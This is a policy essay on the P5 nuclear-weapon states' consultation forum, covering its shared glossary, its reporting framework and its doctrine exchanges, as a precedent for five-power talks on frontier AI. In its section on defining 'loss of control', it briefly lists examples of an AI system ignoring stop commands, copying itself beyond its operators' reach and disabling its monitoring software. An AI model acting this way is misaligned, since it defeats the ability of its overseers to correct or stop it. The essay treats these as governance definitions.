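# The P5 Process of the Nuclear-Weapon States as a Precedent for Five-Power Talks on Frontier AI

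## Background: the five nuclear-weapon states, their forum and the question about AI

The P5 process is a closed forum in which officials of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have consulted one another about nuclear weapons since September 2009. The five are the only nuclear-weapon states under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Some officials call the forum the N5 process, with N for nuclear. The same five governments could open a similar closed channel on the dangers of advanced AI systems, and their seventeen years of nuclear consultations are the best available evidence of how they behave in such a setting.

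### The treaty and its five nuclear-weapon states

The NPT is based on a bargain in which most of its members, the non-nuclear-weapon states, have renounced nuclear weapons. In return they have a right to the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear-weapon states will work towards giving up their weapons. Diplomats call the three parts (disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses) the pillars of the treaty. In the *Statement by the Minister* (2026), France's foreign minister credited the treaty's long life to its architects, who accepted the balance of power and organised it in their mutual interest.

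Under Article VI, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and to bring about nuclear disarmament, and to negotiate a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The article sets no deadline or numerical targets and names no forum for the negotiations. Governments have long argued over its meaning. The five often speak of creating the conditions for disarmament. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that press for faster disarmament, replied in January 2022 that the obligation is unconditional. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of treaty documents, reprints both positions.

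All the parties review the treaty at a Review Conference about every five years. Three annual Preparatory Committee meetings come before each one, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026* from IDSA, an Indian defence research institute. At both the conferences and the preparatory meetings, the non-nuclear-weapon states can call the five nuclear-weapon states to account. The most recent Review Conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, ended without agreement on a final document.

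The five nuclear-weapon states are also the Security Council's permanent members by historical accident. The permanent seats went to the leading powers of the wartime alliance in 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and by then all five had done so. Christopher Ford (2019), then a US assistant secretary of state, pointed out in *The P5, the “N5,” and the NPT Review Conference* that the two groups had once differed. The government of the Republic of China still held China's seat at the UN when it joined the NPT in 1970 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The People's Republic, which had tested a weapon in 1964, took over the seat in 1971 and joined the treaty only in 1992.

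Ford wanted officials to stop using the name "P5" in nuclear matters because it might suggest that states get permanent Security Council seats by having nuclear weapons. Looney (2013) also called the label misleading in *The 'P5' Conferences*, a briefing for the British American Security Information Council. The forum is not a Security Council body and lacks the Council's power to bind other states, and its agenda comes from the NPT. Membership depends on whether a state tested a nuclear weapon before a cutoff date in the 1960s, not on its strength in AI. India and Pakistan are therefore absent, although both have nuclear weapons.

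### How the forum began

The P5 Process began as a British idea. In June 2007 the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, argued for involving the other nuclear-weapon states in work on transparency and confidence-building measures, meaning steps such as notifications or visits that reduce mistrust without limiting weapons. *The Art of the Possible* (Berger and Chalmers, 2014) dates a first meeting of the five on these subjects to the same year. In February 2008 the defence secretary, Des Browne, made the formal proposal, telling the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Britain would like to host a conference of the five. Prime Minister Gordon Brown took up the proposal in a speech in March 2009, and the five met in London on 3 and 4 September that year.

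In London, officials compared nuclear terminology, doctrines and capabilities, and discussed how to verify disarmament and the difficulties of responding to a nuclear accident. They agreed to consider ways to cooperate on accident response, but the 2011 and 2012 conference statements contain nothing further on the subject.

The timing was good because Barack Obama had just committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow were negotiating a new strategic arms treaty, and France had announced new openness about its forces. Berger and Chalmers write that the forum's supporters hoped cooperation among the five would slowly build momentum for disarmament.

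London produced no programme of work. That came from the 2010 Review Conference, where the NPT's members unanimously adopted a plan of 64 actions. Three of them shaped the forum's next years:

- Under Action 5, the nuclear-weapon states were to work together on cutting the number and role of their weapons and on building mutual confidence, and to report on progress to the 2014 Preparatory Committee.
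- Under Action 20, all parties were to report regularly on how they were carrying out the plan.
- Under Action 21, the nuclear-weapon states were to agree on a standard reporting form.

According to Berger and Chalmers, many non-nuclear-weapon states believed that the five submitted reports in 2014 only because the plan set a deadline for that year. The practice continued after the deadline, with France (2025) still reporting under the same three actions more than a decade later. The forum owed its name and first meeting to one of its members, but much of its early productivity to pressure from states outside it. A five-power channel on AI would start with no equivalent of Article VI and no large group of other states entitled to ask every five years what it had done.

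### How the forum works

The P5 Process has no founding treaty or secretariat. The five states take turns as chair (some of them say "coordinator"), in recent years for about twelve months each, and the chair calls the meetings. Decisions need the agreement of all five, so any member can block a text or a topic. Sahil Shah stresses in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that the process is consultative and that its founders did not design it for negotiating treaties.

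Officials attend the P5 meetings. At the Beijing conference of January 2019, the delegations included a Russian deputy minister, a US under secretary of state and a Chinese assistant minister, while France and Britain sent directors from their foreign ministries. Other sessions bring together technical experts. Heads of state have never met in this format, as Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) notes, although the joint statement of January 2022 on preventing nuclear war was issued in the leaders' names. Leaders discuss nuclear risk in person elsewhere and in smaller groups. In a declaration at Shenzhen in November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without Britain or France. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks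 to follow, according to *Рябков* (2026), a report in the Russian daily Kommersant.

Since 2019 the agenda has had five standing items: nuclear doctrines, to which the members have added work on reducing the risk of war; a glossary of nuclear terms; the protocol to the treaty that makes Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone; a possible treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons; and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. *France to Coordinate P5 Process* (Arms Control Today, 2021) reports that, according to an official, France hoped for a concrete result on each item when it took the chair in 2020.

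Little of this reaches the public. Berger and Chalmers, in *Great Expectations*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, relied on interviews with officials and still called the process "largely opaque". Conferences normally end with a joint statement, which often repeats phrases from earlier years. The five have been more open at times. In 2015 they invited some non-nuclear-weapon states to a briefing during the conference for the first time, and Britain reported more and met more outsiders during its turn in 2019 and 2020, according to Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, in his foreword to the European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020). But news of the latest session, held in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, came from diplomats speaking anonymously to Arms Control Today. None of the five governments had described the content by the magazine's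 November issue.

The five states have held ten numbered conferences, the last in December 2021, and only smaller meetings since. Most of the dates below come from the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*.

| Date | Meeting | Chair or host |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 September 2009 | 1st conference, London | United Kingdom |
| 30 June–1 July 2011 | 2nd conference, Paris | France |
| 27–29 June 2012 | 3rd conference, Washington | United States |
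| 18–19 April 2013 | 4th conference, Geneva | Russia |
| 14–15 April 2014 | 5th conference, Beijing | China |
| 4–5 February 2015 | 6th conference, London | United Kingdom |
| 14–15 September 2016 | 7th conference, Washington | United States |
| 30 January 2019 | 8th conference, Beijing | China |
| 12–13 February 2020 | 9th conference, London | United Kingdom |
| 2–3 December 2021 | 10th conference, Paris | France |
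| 2022–23 | No numbered conference | Probably the United States, by order of rotation |
| 29 February and 23 July 2024 | Working-level meetings, Riyadh and Geneva | Russia |
| 4 December 2024 | Expert meeting, Dubai | China |
| From September 2025 | Two meetings by December 2025 | United Kingdom |
| Week of 5 October 2026 | Consultation, New York | France |

The gaps between conferences are some indication of the forum's health. In 2016 the members welcomed France's plan to host the next conference in 2017, but it did not take place. More than two years passed before the Beijing meeting, and France did not host until 2021.

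Britain chaired the P5 Process throughout the Review Conference, and France had taken over by the time of Arms Control Today's November 2026 report. France's foreign minister told the conference on 27 April that France would take over "this summer", and the head of the French delegation used the future tense again on the closing day, 22 May, in Lazar-Sury (2026), *Statement by Ambassador Anne Lazar-Sury*. A late-summer handover would fit the pattern, since France's previous term and Britain's latest one both began in September. A sentence in the November report could leave the impression that France already held the chair when its foreign minister spoke.

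### Briefings and visits, 2011 to 2014

In the forum's first years, its members exchanged prepared statements and also showed one another things, mostly related to verification. Verification means checking that a state has kept an arms control commitment.

Britain had the most to offer. Since 2007 it had worked with Norway, a non-nuclear-weapon state, on how inspectors might confirm that a warhead has been dismantled without learning how to build one. In April 2012 British experts presented the results to colleagues from the other four states in London. Berger and Chalmers report that the work with Norway irritated some of the other nuclear-weapon states, which did not want non-nuclear-weapon states involved in verification research at all.

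At the Washington conference two months later, the Americans briefed the other delegations on activities at the Nevada National Security Site, the former nuclear test site, but the delegations did not visit it. They toured the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a communications centre in the State Department that handles the notifications the United States exchanges under several agreements, including New START (the 2010 US-Russian treaty on strategic arms) and a code of conduct on ballistic missiles. The joint statement accurately describes the tour as a "unilateral measure", since the United States offered it and the others took on no duty to do the same.

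At the 2013 Geneva conference, Russia and the United States explained how New START was working. They also described a joint inspection they had made in Antarctica the year before to check that foreign stations there served only peaceful purposes. In Beijing in 2014, China took the delegations to its national data centre for the treaty banning nuclear tests.

The five states came closest to a joint operation in their work on that treaty. After an expert meeting in Vienna in March 2013, all five contributed equipment and staff to a large practice inspection in Jordan at the end of 2014. By then Russia had annexed Crimea, and Berger and Chalmers judged its relations with the West to be at their worst since the late 1980s. The Beijing conference had still gone ahead that April, and Russian and American officials had briefed side by side on New START.

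The effects of the briefings are harder to establish. Berger and Chalmers found that, apart from projects between pairs of countries, the five had done little work together on verification, and that checking data about existing arsenals was not on the agenda. Particularly little came of the tour of the risk reduction centre. The European Leadership Network commentary noted in April 2026 that the American centre and its Russian counterpart had never lost contact since they opened. But not every pair among the five has a comparable link, and no line connects all of them. Fourteen years after the visit, Shah was still recommending that the five begin by mapping the channels they already have.

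The five states' most visible joint action in these years was staying away from the March 2013 conference in Oslo, where Norway convened 127 countries to discuss the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. All five announced their decisions within days of one another, although some had earlier indicated that they would attend. Looney attributes the decision to coordination within the group, with French objections weighing most. The episode shows that the five can align their behaviour through private consultation, but they did so to resist an outside demand, which is much easier than accepting a constraint on themselves.

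### The question about AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the field advances. The term excludes systems built for a single task, such as recognising aircraft on radar. Catastrophic AI risk means the risk of mass harm from frontier models, through either misuse or loss of human control. Someone could misuse a model to develop a biological weapon or attack a country's power grid. Humans would lose control if a system pursued aims its operators did not intend and they could not stop it.

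The use of AI in nuclear weapons systems is a separate matter. Shah urged the five to set up a working group on AI and bring technologists into their delegations. He was concerned about software that shortens the time leaders have to decide in a crisis or makes it harder to trust what they see. That is a nuclear risk that AI makes worse, and it fits the forum's existing mandate. The risk that a model helps a terrorist group make a pathogen has nothing to do with the NPT, and officials who know about warheads have no special knowledge of it. To address that risk, the five would need a new mandate and largely new people.

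Four questions help to judge whether the nuclear record supports five-power talks on frontier AI: who took part and at what level, what they exchanged or agreed, what changed in their conduct, and whether the arrangement survived hostility among its members.

Officials' rank matters because a warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A yearly meeting of arms control directors may be enough to agree on definitions, but it would be of little help to a government that has just discovered that a dangerous model has escaped its developer's control. As for content, an exchange counts for more if the other states could not have learned it from published documents, and a promise counts for more if outsiders can tell when a state breaks it.

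Whether the five changed their conduct is the hardest thing to establish, because they meet in private. Looney acknowledged that they might be making great strides there, but asked how they could credibly convince outsiders. The sensible response is to look for evidence visible outside the forum, such as a notification sent, a new figure in a national report, or inspectors and equipment arriving in Jordan. Where there is no such evidence, it is fair to infer that their conduct probably did not change.

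A forum's survival can also mislead, because it may last through a war either because its members value it or because it requires so little of them that they would gain nothing by leaving. Ford said bluntly in 2019 that "meetings per se are just that: meetings." He did concede that it would be worrying if the five could not talk at all. That point has some weight for AI, since an open line between hostile governments is useful even in years when nobody uses it. A good precedent would therefore be an exchange that kept its substance while relations were bad, rather than a forum that kept meeting after losing its substance or one that did useful work only while its members were on good terms.

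## The shared glossary and the common reporting form

The P5 states have published two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms and agreed on a common outline for national reports. China led the work on the glossary, and France led the work on reporting.

### How the five agreed on definitions

The five governments first discussed sharing definitions at the London conference in 2009. An official told the European Leadership Network that the idea came from US-Soviet treaty negotiations, where negotiators had tried to narrow differences in how the two sides read the same term. More recently, American and Chinese scientists had compiled a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, and their work led to the five governments' project, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

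The 2011 Paris conference set up a working group on the glossary, and the five states approved its work plan in Washington a year later. China's initial call for terms produced more than 2,000, which the group cut to between 200 and 300 (Chandley, 2015, *The "P5 Process" History and What to Expect in 2015*). Experts met in Beijing for two days each September from 2012 to 2014 and kept in touch between meetings. They worked by consensus, as elsewhere in the forum.

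China Atomic Energy Press printed the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) in April 2015, with each entry in English, Chinese, French and Russian. China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations submitted it to that year's Review Conference on behalf of all five states, with its *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2015). The foreword gives a total of 227 terms, but the English index lists only 187. The higher figure appears to include an appendix that names treaties and organisations without defining them.

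The five states write in the foreword that the glossary has no legal status. Its definitions do not change the meaning of a term in any treaty or national law, and do not commit any government, legally or politically, to a position in later talks.

### What the entries settle

Most of the entries concern physics, reactors and inspections. Criticality, for example, is the state in which "on average, one fission is expected to occur for each previous fission". Physicists in all five countries already agreed on that. Even in these technical entries, the translations do not always match. The English text describes spontaneous fission as the same process as fission set off by a neutron, but without an outside trigger, while the Russian text describes the two as completely different. The English entry on "stockpile stewardship", the upkeep of warheads without test explosions, gives a general definition,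 but the French heading calls it an American programme.

The glossary's wording is loose where the governments disagree. The P5 Working Group defined nuclear disarmament as the process leading to a world without nuclear weapons "and any measure contributing hereto", and added that the term may also refer to the end state. The entry mentions no deadline or verification. A government could count almost any step as disarmament under this definition.

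The glossary defines transparency as a state's "voluntary disclosure" of information about its security policies, "based on the principle of undiminished security for all". Washington has long complained that China discloses too little about the size and purpose of its nuclear build-up. The definition does not resolve that complaint, because a state that publishes no warhead numbers can reply that disclosure is voluntary and that more of it would reduce its security.

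The index has no entry for other contested terms, such as deterrence, strategic stability and no first use (a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons). The section on strategic policy has only one entry, nuclear parity, which exists when two countries' forces "are perceived to be approximately equal". The entry does not specify who has to perceive this. The definition of arms reductions covers both strategic and non-strategic warheads, but no entry explains how to distinguish them.

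Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University, identified further gaps at a discussion in Washington in May 2016, according to The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016). One was the difference between deterrence, which uses nuclear weapons to preserve the status quo, and compellence, which uses them to change it. Another was the meaning of "threat". In Li's account, Americans see a threat when an actor has both the ability and the intention to do harm, while the Chinese speak of a security challenge whenever a situation is dangerous, regardless of intent. His example was an American warhead designed to penetrate the ground. Washington considered it no threat to China because it was a response to North Korea, while Beijing objected that it made nuclear use more likely. Agreed definitions might have helped each side understand the other's objections, though they would not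 have ended the dispute.

### The second edition

The five restarted work on the glossary at their Beijing conference in January 2019. The working group met three times in Beijing that year and once in London in February 2020. The European Leadership Network reported that China wanted a long document that would show progress, while officials from other members doubted that they could finish in months a task they had expected in 2015 to take several years. At the London conference, the five announced that the text was finished, subject to approval in their capitals. China submitted it to the United Nations at the end of 2021 as *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2021), a working paper for the postponed Review Conference.

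The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms (2022 Edition)* (2022) is a supplement of 60 new terms, and the earlier entries do not reappear in it. Strategic policy gained three:

- To "de-target" is to ensure that missiles "are not targeted on the national territory of any state in peacetime". The entry leaves out how quickly a crew could enter a target again, which largely determines what the measure is worth.
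- "Nuclear declaratory policy" is policy on nuclear forces that a government announces in public statements and documents. The definition is accurate and does not touch the usual dispute, which is whether other governments should believe the announcement.
- "Positive security assurances" are promises to help a non-nuclear-weapon state that suffers or faces a nuclear attack. Neither edition has an entry for negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against such states. Those promises would restrict what the five may do with their own weapons.

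The new chapter on verification is better. Its twelve entries include two terms that outsiders easily confuse. In equipment authentication, inspectors satisfy themselves that a measuring device gives accurate readings and that nobody has tampered with it. In equipment certification, the inspected state satisfies itself that the same device is safe, has no hidden functions and will not leak secrets. Negotiators who used one word for both checks would soon misunderstand each other. The chapter also defines an information barrier as technology or procedures that let inspectors take the measurement they need while keeping unrelated secrets from them.

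In 2015 the five wrote that they intended to revise the glossary eventually. In the 2022 foreword, they promised only to discuss the glossary's topics further. The chairs' statements on the 2024 and 2025 meetings, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, do not mention the glossary.

### The reporting form

The 2010 action plan called for a standard reporting form that would cover only information given voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". The five considered proposals in Washington in 2012 and continued the work under French leadership from 2013. By the Beijing conference of April 2014 they had agreed on what they called a reporting framework, and they presented their national reports to one another there before submitting them to the NPT's other members.

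"Framework" was the more accurate word. Chandley notes that it supplies a heading for each topic but requires no figures, and that the first reports varied in how much they disclosed. Readers can compare how the five governments describe their doctrine or their support for civilian nuclear energy, but they can total the arsenals or measure changes between reports only if each government volunteers the necessary figures. International Policy Digest's *Russia, China, and the P5 Process* (2015) attributes the lack of progress on transparency chiefly to China's refusal to give meaningful numbers for its arsenal, and to Russia's refusal to enter new transparency agreements until all nuclear-armed states took part.

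A stricter form could have given outsiders more information while keeping disclosure voluntary. For instance, it could have asked each government either to state its number of warheads or to write that it declined, which would have shown readers what each government was withholding. Under the framework, a government can write in general terms and leave the figure out without saying so.

### Whether the glossary was worth the effort

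The International Policy Digest article called the glossary "the one area of little urgency" to the non-nuclear-weapon states, and said it succeeded because its subject was technical and therefore politically neutral. Critics interviewed by the European Leadership Network were angrier, complaining that the five had borrowed many definitions from existing glossaries, including those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. One said the exercise added "insult to injury" at a time when the five were questioning whether their earlier disarmament commitments still applied.

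Officials replied that agreeing on terms is part of the technical groundwork for disarmament, and that the five had reaffirmed earlier work by adopting existing definitions. This argument has some merit, because the entries on missile launchers use the vocabulary of treaties between Washington and Moscow, to which China, France and Britain never belonged. If the five ever negotiated limits together, they would start with an agreed description of a launcher. Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior US official for arms control, and Li Bin both defended the glossary as a necessary step, despite the gaps Li had pointed out.

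The officials' argument implies that later talks would use the shared terms. This remains untested for the technical entries, because the five have held no negotiation since 2015 in which the definition of a launcher could matter. The claim looks weaker for strategic policy. The five kept discussing their nuclear doctrines, but the working group had left out the words they most needed for those discussions. In June 2020, five years after the first edition, King's College London's *The P5 Process* (2020) was still suggesting that the five refer to the glossary when discussing doctrine.

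Defenders also argue that the work taught officials to cooperate, and the evidence for this is better. The five states had gone two years without a conference when they met in Beijing in January 2019. The glossary group met within a month of that conference and held four meetings in a year. A meeting on doctrines planned for November 2019 was postponed to January 2020 and had still not taken place by July. The glossary group seems to have had more reason to keep meeting because it had a draft to finish, while the doctrine meeting was only for exchanging views. But the glossary was also the safer subject, and it is unclear from the record which of these differences kept the group meeting.

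Critics have a weak case that the glossary distracted the five from disarmament. The critics themselves report that Russia and China opposed joint work on verification, and that China would not consider a ban on producing material for weapons. These objections were unrelated to the glossary, so dropping it would not have removed them. The critics can fairly say, however, that the glossary gave the five something to show at Review Conferences when they had little else.

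### What an AI glossary would need

In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern machine learning, asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents. The practical case for one is strong, since a promise to report incidents means little until the governments know what counts as an incident. A glossary without legal status would also be easy for them to accept. The nuclear precedent is less encouraging, because the five states, working by consensus, defined terms from physics precisely but political terms vaguely. The first edition of their glossary also took four years from the creation of the working group, and the most capable AI models change greatly in that time.

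Five-power talks on AI would have to start with translation. The nuclear experts had to separate safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns theft and sabotage. In Chinese they used *anquan* for safety and *anbao* for security, although *anquan* can mean either in ordinary use. In Russian they used *bezopasnost* for both and added the word "physical" for security. Negotiators discussing "AI safety" would have to make the same choice of terms.

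"Control" is easier to misunderstand. The French text of the glossary uses *contrôle* for "monitoring" and *maîtrise* for the "control" in "arms control". The Russian text uses *kontrol* both in "arms control" and in the term for inspection methods. "Loss of control" could therefore suggest to one delegation that people can no longer stop a system, and to another that they can no longer see what it is doing. These two problems call for different responses.

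Once the terms match across languages, much of the work of defining "loss of control" is technical. Experts could list events that an engineer can confirm: a system keeps running after a stop command, copies itself to computers its operators cannot reach, or disables the software that monitors it. The political dispute begins with military systems that governments have deliberately allowed to act without approval for each step, because those governments will insist that the systems are under control. A government whose developers could not stop their model would also have a motive to blame foreign hackers rather than admit it.

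"AI incident" is the most political of the three terms. Specialists could agree on what a report should contain, such as the time of discovery, the harm done and whether the event is continuing. They could probably agree on a scale of severity too. But only governments can decide whether a state must report an attack that its own intelligence service carried out with AI, or a near miss in a private laboratory that would reveal what the laboratory was building. A definition that left these questions open would fail in the cases where a warning mattered most.

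A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance in designing a pathogen, above which a model needs special precautions. The nuclear glossary defines a similar term, "significant quantity", as roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a bomb. The IAEA sets it at eight kilograms for plutonium, and the figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. An AI threshold would depend on the test, the tools the model may use and how hard the testers try, and experts would have to specify all of these and revise them often. Setting the threshold is a political choice, because at first it would bind mainly American and Chinese companies, and each government would seek the level that hampered the other more.

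The five governments could avoid the worst fault of the nuclear glossary by printing their own definitions side by side wherever they could not agree on one. An official who received a warning about an "incident" would then at least know what the sender meant by the word.

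## The exchanges on nuclear doctrine

The glossary had no entries for deterrence, strategic stability or no first use, so the five have had to explain their differences on these subjects in person, through doctrine exchanges. A nuclear doctrine is a state's declared policy on when and why it would use nuclear weapons. In an exchange, officials of each state present their doctrine and take questions from the others. A delegation might ask what a phrase in a published document means, or how a new weapon fits a declared policy. Before a meeting that Britain convened in New York in October 2019, the delegations sent one another their doctrines. At the meeting they made short national statements and then asked questions, according to the European Leadership Network.

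### The purpose of an exchange

When governments see missiles leaving a base or submarines leaving port in a crisis, they interpret these movements partly based on what they believe about the other side's doctrine. If they misunderstand that doctrine, they may mistake a precaution for preparation to attack.

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and its mobile missile units have traditionally kept their warheads in central storage. If China feared an American strike on its arsenal during a crisis over Taiwan, it might order crews to fit the warheads and disperse. Under Chinese doctrine, this would help some weapons survive so that China could answer a nuclear attack. American analysts who doubt China's promise could read the same order as preparation for a first strike and recommend putting US bombers on alert. Chinese officers would then see the bomber alert as preparation for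 the strike they had feared. Both alerts would be defensive, but each government would have less time to decide what to do next.

If Chinese officials had explained years earlier why their crews might fit warheads, the American analysts would have had another explanation to weigh, though they would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

### From London in 2009 to a promised public event

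The exchange at the London conference of September 2009 is the one outsiders know most about, because a cable from the US embassy there later leaked. In the cable, which the New Zealand news site Scoop published as *Cablegate* (2009), American diplomats rated their own delegation and the British as highly transparent and the Russians and French as moderately so. They rated China the least transparent, although its delegate had given "a good presentation on the importance of transparency".

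The details support the Americans' ranking, although the Americans were not neutral judges. British officials said their country had about 160 warheads, carried at most 48 on each submarine and needed several days to activate and target a weapon. The Chinese delegate replied that he could not say much about his country's capabilities. He referred the others to a published white paper and later gave them copies of the relevant pages.

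Several of the other presentations also drew on published material, such as a speech by France's president and Russia's official military doctrine. The discussion was more revealing. When a British official asked what each state found hardest to disclose, the Russians named their future plans, because publishing them would make later negotiations harder. They also said they could hardly discuss tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons until they understood American intentions on missile defence. The Americans' most sensitive subject was operational planning, which they found difficult to share even within their own government.

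The five discussed doctrine again at later conferences, and Britain led the work after it became a standing agenda item in 2019. In London in February 2020, the five agreed that their experts would keep meeting after the next Review Conference. They also confirmed a plan to present their doctrines together at a side event at that conference. Ford had said two months earlier that the five would answer questions there.

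*Policy Recommendations* (2019), by King's College London with the European Leadership Network, proposed a joint paper for the event. Each government would answer the same questions: what role nuclear weapons play in its security strategy, how its forces support that strategy, and when it would consider using these weapons. Readers could then have compared the answers directly.

The pandemic delayed the Review Conference until August 2022, by which time Russia had invaded Ukraine. In July and December 2021, the five had repeated their promise of a side event. The later chairs' statements in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* mention neither a joint event nor a joint paper.

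### Dubai and the British chair

Russia did not disclose in its press releases what delegates discussed at the meetings it chaired in 2024. China took over as chair that August and led an expert meeting in New York on 10 October, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China convened another expert meeting, this one on nuclear doctrines, in Dubai on 4 December.

The public record of the Dubai meeting is mainly a five-sentence press release from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China Chaired a P5 meeting on Nuclear Doctrines* (2024). The ministry called the discussion candid, a word diplomats often use for meetings at which the parties disagreed openly. It wrote that the five had agreed the discussion was a timely way to understand one another's doctrines and avoid miscalculation.

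President Putin had approved a revised Russian doctrine only weeks before the meeting. AL24 News' *Top 5 Nuclear Powers Convene to Discuss Nuclear Doctrines* noted that it covers nuclear responses to conventional attacks and cases in which a nuclear-armed state supports a non-nuclear one, as Western governments were doing in Ukraine. The Chinese release does not indicate whether the other delegations raised the revision or how the Russians explained it. Still, Russian and Western officials discussed nuclear doctrine in the same room during the war.

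After Britain took over in September 2025, the exchanges covered doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce it, according to the British report to the 2026 Review Conference. Discussing perceptions is a useful addition, because a government that understands a rival's doctrine can still misjudge what the rival fears.

### How the five doctrines differ

The table sets out what the five delegations said in London in 2009, with later additions for Russia and China. The most important difference is that only China rules out using nuclear weapons first.

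| State | First use | Declared role of nuclear weapons | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Ruled out in all circumstances | To survive a nuclear attack and answer it | Whether the promise would hold in a war, and how it fits a growing arsenal |
| France | Possible | To protect against all types of aggression, in defence only | Which attacks would be serious enough |
| Russia | Possible | To answer a nuclear attack on Russia or its allies, or a major conventional attack; the 2024 revision also covers some attacks by non-nuclear states with nuclear-armed backers | How early in a losing war Russia would use them |
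| United Kingdom | Possible | To defend and deter with the smallest sufficient force | The conditions for use, which Britain deliberately leaves vague |
| United States | Possible | To deter attacks with nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and help deter major conventional attacks, on itself and its allies | Which conventional attacks would qualify |

Some of these uncertainties are intentional. The British delegation said in 2009 that ambiguity about when it would use its nuclear weapons made them a better deterrent. An exchange can clear up accidental confusion, but a government that wants its rivals to remain unsure will not answer their most important questions.

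### China's proposal for mutual no first use

China has long urged the other four to adopt its policy of no first use. In January 1994 it sent them a draft treaty under which all five would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. China and Russia exchanged such a promise later that year (State Council Information Office of China, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, 2025). In London in 2009, China's delegate again called for a binding agreement.

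In July 2024, shortly before becoming chair, China offered the other four a choice between a treaty and a political statement. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs included draft elements as a basis for discussion. A statement would have been easier to agree on because no parliament would have needed to ratify it. China still listed the initiative among its papers for the 2026 Review Conference.

China would give up nothing that it claims to want under the proposal, but the other four states would lose an option that their doctrines preserve. Britain told the London conference that it could not make the promise because its forces lacked the size and strategic depth of other nuclear powers' forces. France regards its nuclear weapons as protection against every kind of aggression, and Russia reserves the right to use its own in response to a major conventional attack. The United States would have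 to tell allies in Europe and Asia that it would no longer threaten to use nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion by Russia or China.

American officials focused on whether China's own promise was credible. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, said in Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* that she would like Chinese officials to explain how the policy fitted the weapons they were developing. Her colleague Bonnie Jenkins raised the same question in the Senate, according to Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. Another State Department official, quoted in The Washington Times (2024), was harsher and called the proposal a likely attempt to "deflect responsibility" after China had suspended arms control consultations with the United States.

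Chinese officials interviewed by the European Leadership Network answered such doubts by arguing that China was modernising its arsenal so that enough of it would survive a first strike, and that its no-first-use promise was credible because it had no launch-on-warning posture. Launch on warning means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any land. But Mount (2024), an analyst of nuclear strategy, notes that the United States expects China to prepare many of its new silo-based and submarine-based weapons for such a launch. China's State Council Information Office also wrote in its 2025 white paper that the country was improving its early warning and rapid response. A launch on warning would be consistent with no first use if the warning were correct, but if it were false, China would have started a nuclear war while believing it was keeping its promise.

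This problem would suit a doctrine exchange well. Arms Control Today's *Biden Arms Policy Stays Course Despite Buildup* reported that Pranay Vaddi, a White House arms control official, suggested that China pursue its no-first-use proposal among the five. China did not mention no first use in its press release on the Dubai meeting, so outsiders cannot tell whether it took up the suggestion.

### Evidence that the exchanges helped

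The European Leadership Network interviewed more than 60 officials and experts, and officials from all five states told it that the exchanges on nuclear doctrine were of "immense value". One said he had asked another delegation about something his own government did not understand, and the answer cleared it up. A diplomat from outside the five called the work irreplaceable.

The study also shows how little anyone can verify about the exchanges. At the London conference in 2020, researchers pressed the five for examples of misunderstandings that the exchanges had resolved, but the officials declined to give any. The researchers thought the officials probably wanted to avoid embarrassing one another. They recommended that the five submit three examples in writing to the next Review Conference. This would have been a modest test, since the five could have left out names and dates.

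The exchanges depend on secrecy, because officials who expect their answers to appear in a newspaper will just repeat published doctrine. But secrecy also means nearly all the favourable evidence comes from people with a professional interest in the forum. They may well be right, but the public record would look the same whether the exchanges had kept a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis or had achieved nothing.

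Published policy is better evidence, and it gives little support to the claim that the talks changed doctrine. Topychkanov (2020) found that leaders of nuclear-armed states were moving away from using the weapons only to deter other nuclear weapons, and putting more emphasis on nuclear responses to conventional attacks and even cyberattacks. According to the Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference*, the five signalled continued or growing reliance on nuclear weapons in the years before the 2022 Review Conference. Russia's 2024 revision of its doctrine continued this trend. China kept its no-first-use promise, but had made it decades before the forum existed.

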